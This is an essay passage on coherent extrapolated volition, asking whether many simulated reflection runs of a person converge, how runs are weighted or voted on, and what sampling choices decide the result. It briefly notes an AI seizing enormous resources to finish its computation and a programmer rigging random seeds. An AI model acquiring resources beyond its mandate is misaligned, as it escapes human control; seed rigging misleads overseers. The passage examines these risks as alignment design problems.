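If this argument is right, extrapolating Fred from a single run misrepresents him. But there are reasons to doubt every step, and the third doesn't follow from the first two. If no endpoint is better than the others, they may all count, or any one of them may be enough.

### Whether reflection converges

In ordinary life, people's values seem to depend on accidents. Fred takes a job in one town instead of another, befriends a nurse instead of a gambler, and thirty years later cares about different things. Ideal reflection would eventually give both versions of Fred the same information, but their values might still differ. Suppose his intuitions about loyalty conflict with his intuitions about fairness. He can use facts to predict what each choice would lead to. But if he can't work out from a few facts what to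 want for its own sake, he probably can't work it out from a complete set either. He still has to decide how much each intuition counts, and that may depend on what he encountered first.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill on whether future people would come to agree about what is good, compares reflection to a walk. Two people who start at the same spot must still be close together after 10 metres, but a slight difference in direction puts them far apart after 100 miles. If their directions differ by 5 degrees, they are 87 centimetres apart after 10 metres and 14 kilometres apart after 100 miles.

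If every step goes in a random direction, the gap grows more slowly, and walking 16,000 times as far makes the typical gap only about 127 times larger. In both versions the walkers separate because nothing pulls them back together. An argument that every careful thinker eventually accepts would pull them back, and the dispute about convergence is largely about how many such arguments exist.

Forethought doubts that there are enough. People now agree that health and wealth are valuable partly because both are useful for almost any goal. This agreement could break down once technology lets people pursue their ultimate goals directly. Even two utilitarians would have to agree on which physical structures produce the most happiness and which experiences are best, including experiences nobody has had. If there is no objective truth about these questions, Forethought sees no reason for different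 people to settle on the same answer.

Reruns of Fred share his intuitions and habits of thought, so they have more in common than different people do. They could agree wherever he already has a firm view, whether or not there is an objective truth. The argument is stronger on questions where he starts with no view, because a small accident can then more easily change what he concludes.

Spread may be small on the questions an AI would face first. A forum post, *CEV*, observes that a fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian might behave much the same in everyday life, but each would design a universe that the others would find hellish. It concludes that coherence gets harder the further you extrapolate, and suggests first finding out what people agree on, then extrapolating only that. One reader replied that people could compromise on a joint goal instead of trying to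 conquer each other. Another suggested that a good extrapolation would mostly confront people with concrete situations, where ideology has less influence than in their visions of utopia.

Some of the spread could also come from unfinished thinking. *Bounded Morality* (2026), which treats moral reasoning as computation with limited resources, points out that two agents with the same values can disagree because one considers more of the beings affected while the other traces consequences further ahead. Both may be approximating the same ideal answer. An AI can test for this by continuing its runs. If forty runs split 24 to 16 after ten simulated years but 38 to 2 after fifty, most of the early spread came from stopping too soon. If they still split 24 to 16 after fifty, there are probably two endpoints.

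One run may be enough if it lasts long enough. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, proposed defining an AI's goal through a simulated human in a virtual environment with enormous computing power. The human thinks for a very long time and then specifies a goal, which the AI adopts. The hope is that the human's views will have converged by then. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a goal by describing how to find it. Christiano thought his proposal was the first precise goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI.

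But two runs that have both settled down can still reach different results, as some did in Freivogel's simulations of reflective equilibrium.

With enough computing power, Fred, the simulated human, could check for path dependence himself. He could simulate younger copies of himself who read the same books in a different order, compare their conclusions, and take any disagreements into account before announcing his own. The AI would then run only one extrapolation, but the sampling inside it would use just as much computation. Fred would decide how many copies to make and what to do about the results, and those decisions could still depend on accidents that happened before he thought of checking.

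Someone unsure whether reflection converges might bet that it does. If it does, they gain by following it, and if it doesn't, no answer is better than any other, so they lose nothing. The bet is reasonable for someone whose values are still vague. But if Fred is already committed to looking after his family, and an arbitrary run would lead him to abandon that commitment, following that run would be a loss by his present standards.

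### Which routes count

A run in which a hypnotist implants Fred's conclusions mostly reflects what the hypnotist wants, so the AI should discard it. Yudkowsky similarly thought that CEV might judge some social influences not worth extrapolating, and would not search for the most appealing trash-talk television. If all the remaining runs reached the same endpoint, it would be privileged after all. Discarding runs also requires more computing. If 30% of them are unusable, getting 231 good ones takes about 330.

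Telling manipulation from good reasoning is fairly easy when there is a fact to check, as when a speaker persuades Fred that two and two make five. It is harder with values. One possible test is whether the same method could have persuaded Fred of anything. Hypnosis fails this test, but so does growing up in a particular town, since Fred would have loved a different one just as much.

The test also misses influences that work because of their content. Suppose most people who spend a year in a certain monastery come to think that ambition is worthless. The monks tell no lies, and visitors can leave whenever they like. Fred is ambitious and expects that the monks would convert him too. He regards this as brainwashing, though after the year he would call it insight.

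Somebody has to decide whether the monastery belongs in Fred's ideal reflection. The AI could look for a standard that does not depend on Fred, such as full information. But full information might lead him to either view of ambition, and adding requirements such as empathy or calm brings in the designer's values. The AI could instead use Fred's present opinions about how to reflect, but these may conflict or be mistaken. He might, for example, favour a method that locks in his prejudices before he learns anything.

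The AI can't choose a method of reflection by using the opinions about reflection that Fred would have after reflecting ideally, because it has to know what ideal reflection is to find out those opinions. Requiring only that Fred approve of the method afterwards excludes very little. For example, if Fred were converted at a monastery, he would recommend going there.

More checking does not solve the problem. If ten copies of Fred think for a thousand years and ten more check each step, Fred can still ask why there weren't a hundred copies, or who checked the checkers. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a similar argument about aligning AI in general. Preferences about how to resolve conflicts between values are themselves values, so people can disagree about them too.

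Yudkowsky accepted that the regress has to end in somebody's choice. He wrote that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum", so the programmers have to build a first version that works well enough to find out what humanity would prefer instead.

Another proposal is to weight the runs using votes, cast within each run, on in which runs the reflection went properly. Votes from runs with more weight count for more, and the AI repeats the calculation until the weights stop changing. If a hostile AI took over the simulated world in one run, votes from the other runs would presumably leave that run with little weight.

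A simple version of this works badly when the runs form two camps. Suppose each run divides one vote between the camps. If both camps vote only for themselves, the weights never change, so a 60-40 split stays 60-40. But if camp A votes only for itself while the more tolerant runs in camp B give half of each vote to A, B's weight halves every round until A has practically all of it. Even if A starts with one run in a hundred, B has less than 1% of the weight after seven rounds. The calculation therefore favors intolerant runs, and a run that ended in a cult could gain a lot of weight. A better voting rule might prevent this, but somebody would have to choose it.

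### Any endpoint or all of them

Suppose two endpoints still remain and neither is better. Yudkowsky would have CEV check whether one of the possible designs obviously stood out. If several remained, each the best by its own standard, his response was "okay. Whatever", as long as humanity ended up somewhere nice to live. He pointed out that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window might change the destiny of the species anyway, and he offered to choose the random seeds by rolling thirteen dice.

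Like a single extrapolation, Fred's real reflection will happen only once, and accidents will help decide where it ends. Nobody thinks Fred betrays himself by living one life without consulting the others he might have lived. A single run with a randomly chosen order of arguments therefore seems no worse for him than real reflection.

But a person who chooses the seed can rig the result. A programmer who likes an endpoint with a 1% probability can try 459 seeds, with a 99% chance of finding one that leads there, and then present that run as Fred's volition. The programmers could prevent this by publishing the seed before anyone makes a run. A single run would then be fair, though it could still end badly.

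To guard against a bad ending, Yudkowsky considered appointing a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. If 90% of endpoints are acceptable and the judge always recognizes them, it takes 1.1 runs on average to get a yes. But the judge must be able to tell a bad outcome from a strange one, which is difficult. Yudkowsky imagined someone from the America of 1800 inspecting the America of 2000, and expected that even a very good future would contain something that would horrify people today.

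The case for learning the whole distribution is clearer if there is a moral truth for Fred's reflection to find. Each run is then like a measurement, and combining many runs reduces random error, though not the errors they share. *The Specification Trap* notes that if objective moral facts exist, aligning an AI becomes an estimation problem. The distribution would then be evidence about those facts, but a rare endpoint could still be the right one.

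If there is no such truth, an average of Fred's endpoints does not estimate anything. Half of his runs might end with him devoted to music and half with him devoted to medicine, and a life split equally between the two could disappoint every version of him. Taking a vote among the runs or picking one at random also needs a justification. The obvious source is Fred's own attitudes, but that again raises the question of which attitudes count.

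Fred could reject even a unanimous result. If every run ended with him cruel, he might decide that the procedure was faulty, or choose not to become that person. Forethought suspects that many people would find their idealized selves undesirably alien, and points to an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith for more. Fred can treat his possible selves as advisers and decide how far to trust each one. He could get good advice from five of them without knowing what share of all possible advisers would agree.

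*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that humanity has a hidden goal for an AI to discover. It discusses Yudkowsky's story about an atheist and a team of al-Qaeda programmers, who each ask what advice they would want the other to follow when building an AI. According to the paper, the two sides discover that they share a single extrapolated volition. But in the story they mainly agree on a procedure, and Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether projects that followed it would still have anything to fight over. The procedure could have several endpoints even if everyone accepted it.

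An AI can also use the distribution without adopting any one endpoint. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the value of a possible world *w* as:

*U(w) = how good I would judge w to be after idealized reflection*

The AI then picks the action with the highest expected value of *U*. The definition assumes that there is one judgment for the AI to be uncertain about, but the same calculation works if the AI averages over several endpoints. For example, suppose Fred's endpoints score two plans like this:

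| Plan | Score at endpoint A (60% of runs) | Score at endpoint B (40% of runs) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Modest | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The bold plan scores higher at the most common endpoint, but the modest plan has the higher expected value. The bold plan would have the higher expected value only if more than 90% of runs ended at A, so the AI does not need to know A's share precisely. If it makes ten runs and picks the bold plan only when all ten end at A, it makes the wrong choice 0.6% of the time. It does need scores that are comparable across the two endpoints, and these may be hard to get if the endpoints are different moral theories.

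Sometimes one division of resources can almost fully satisfy the values at both endpoints. Forethought imagines a future in which most people hold fairly ordinary moral views and a smaller group wants as much total wellbeing as possible. The first group could have the Milky Way and the second all the other galaxies, and each would consider the result close to ideal. To divide resources this way between Fred's endpoints, an AI would need to know roughly what the values at each endpoint were, but probably not whether 30% or 35% of the runs led to a given endpoint.

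### Prediction without simulation

An AI that needs the whole distribution may be able to work it out by reasoning. In Christiano's proposal, the AI does not have to carry out the simulated human's reflection if it can reason about the probable result. Some models of path dependence allow this. List's theorem needs only the person's initial dispositions. In the model by Gelastopoulos and colleagues, a little arithmetic shows how often the less appealing option wins, so there is no need to simulate crowds.

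These shortcuts work because the models are simple and somebody has written down their rules, but nobody has written down Fred's. The AI could train a predictor on completed runs, but it would have to make those runs first, and the predictor might miss an endpoint that never appeared among them. It is also unclear how accurate an approximate prediction must be to count as faithful.

The AI also has to be able to reason about such an abstract goal before it becomes powerful enough to do harm. If it couldn't find a shortcut, it might take over enormous resources to carry out the full computation. A goal that depends on reflection that needs so much computation could therefore be dangerous even if the reflection would have ended well.

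Another reason to prefer prediction is that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person may be conscious, which would make every run a life. For Fred alone, 266 runs of fifty years would contain 13,300 years of experience. For eight billion people, the figure would be about 106 trillion years, many of which could be miserable, and somebody would have to decide what happened to everyone when the runs ended. Coarser runs might avoid creating people, but nobody knows how much detail is safe to include, and predicting a long train of thought accurately may require a lot of detail.

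If these problems have solutions, computing power may eventually be plentiful enough that the number of runs hardly matters. Forethought expects that each person will be able to make billions of runs, each covering millions of years of reflection, from different starting points and with different ways of reflecting. A billion independent runs would estimate the share that reach a particular endpoint to within about 0.004 percentage points, with 99% confidence, but that share would depend on which runs the AI chose to make.

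### What to vary

Before sampling starts, somebody has to decide which orders, wordings and accidents can vary and how often each should occur. This choice can determine the result, as it does in the example with *p*, *q* and "if *p* then *q*":

| How the AI draws the order | View A | View B | View C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six orders equally likely | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| The conditional always comes last | 0% | 100% | 0% |
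| The conditional always comes first | 50% | 0% | 50% |

An AI might put the conditional last because people often consider plain claims before the connections between them. It could also put the conditional first, so that Fred knows how the claims are related before he judges them. Both are sensible ways to teach somebody, but they never lead to the same endpoint, and more runs would only confirm whichever result the AI had built in by choosing the order.

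Wording raises the same problem. In the disease experiment, far more people chose the certain option when the question mentioned lives saved than when it mentioned deaths. If Fred's runs behaved like those people and the AI used each wording half the time, 47% of runs would choose the certain option. If the AI instead drew at random from a list with ten versions about lives saved and one about deaths, 67% would choose it, and the majority would have changed because of how somebody wrote the list.

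So giving every item on a list equal weight is less neutral than it sounds. The AI could instead weight each order and wording by the probability that Fred would meet it in real life. This fits the argument that real reflection happens only once, but it gives a lot of weight to whatever advertisers and partisan newspapers would show him. Idealized reflection was supposed to correct for such influences. The AI could also ask Fred how to set the weights, but his answer might depend on how it asked.

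Even the method of reflection can vary. Forethought lists several choices that a person would have to make about it:

- how to resolve inconsistencies, if at all
- how much weight to give initial intuitions compared with simplicity
- which arguments to accept as persuasive
- how far reflection may depart from the original preferences

With only three settings for each, there are 81 methods.

The AI can sometimes avoid choosing weights for these methods by testing each one separately. If at least 95% of runs approve a plan under every method, then at least 95% approve it however the methods are weighted. To be 99% confident that all 81 methods meet this threshold, the AI needs 176 runs from each, all approving the plan, or 14,256 runs in total. Testing a single method would take only 90 runs, but someone who preferred another method on the list could then dispute the result.

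If approval is 95% under some methods and 20% under others, somebody has to decide which methods Fred's volition should depend on, because more runs will not settle that. Two people could reasonably decide differently.

### Leaving the decision to Fred

When legitimate runs disagree, the AI could leave the question to Fred, in line with Yudkowsky's rule about keeping options open. It could stop sampling as soon as two runs ended differently, so it would not have to estimate any probabilities. This takes three runs on average if the two endpoints are equally common, and just over five if they split 80/20.

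Yudkowsky also thought that some answers don't exist until people make a decision. He considered it quite unlikely that a grand unifying theory would tell everyone what to care about. He added that people can't get an answer from their volitions if their only procedure is to ask them. If an extrapolated Fred kept waiting to hear what an extrapolated Fred would want, he would never reach a conclusion. At some point he has to choose, and the real Fred may be as entitled to make that choice as any simulated one.

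Leaving questions open for too long can do harm. *robin hanson on the long reflection* discusses a proposal for humanity to put off irreversible changes, perhaps for centuries, while it works out its values. The economist Robin Hanson objects that people would get used to a static world and might come to see it as ideal. If ending the period required a strong consensus, any small group could prolong it, perhaps forever. An AI that left every disputed question open could keep the world static in much the same way.

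Some questions also have deadlines. If Fred is unconscious and needs an operation today, the AI can't wait for him to make up his mind, and doing nothing might kill him. The operation would let him decide for himself later, which is a good reason to go ahead even if his runs disagree about nearly everything else.
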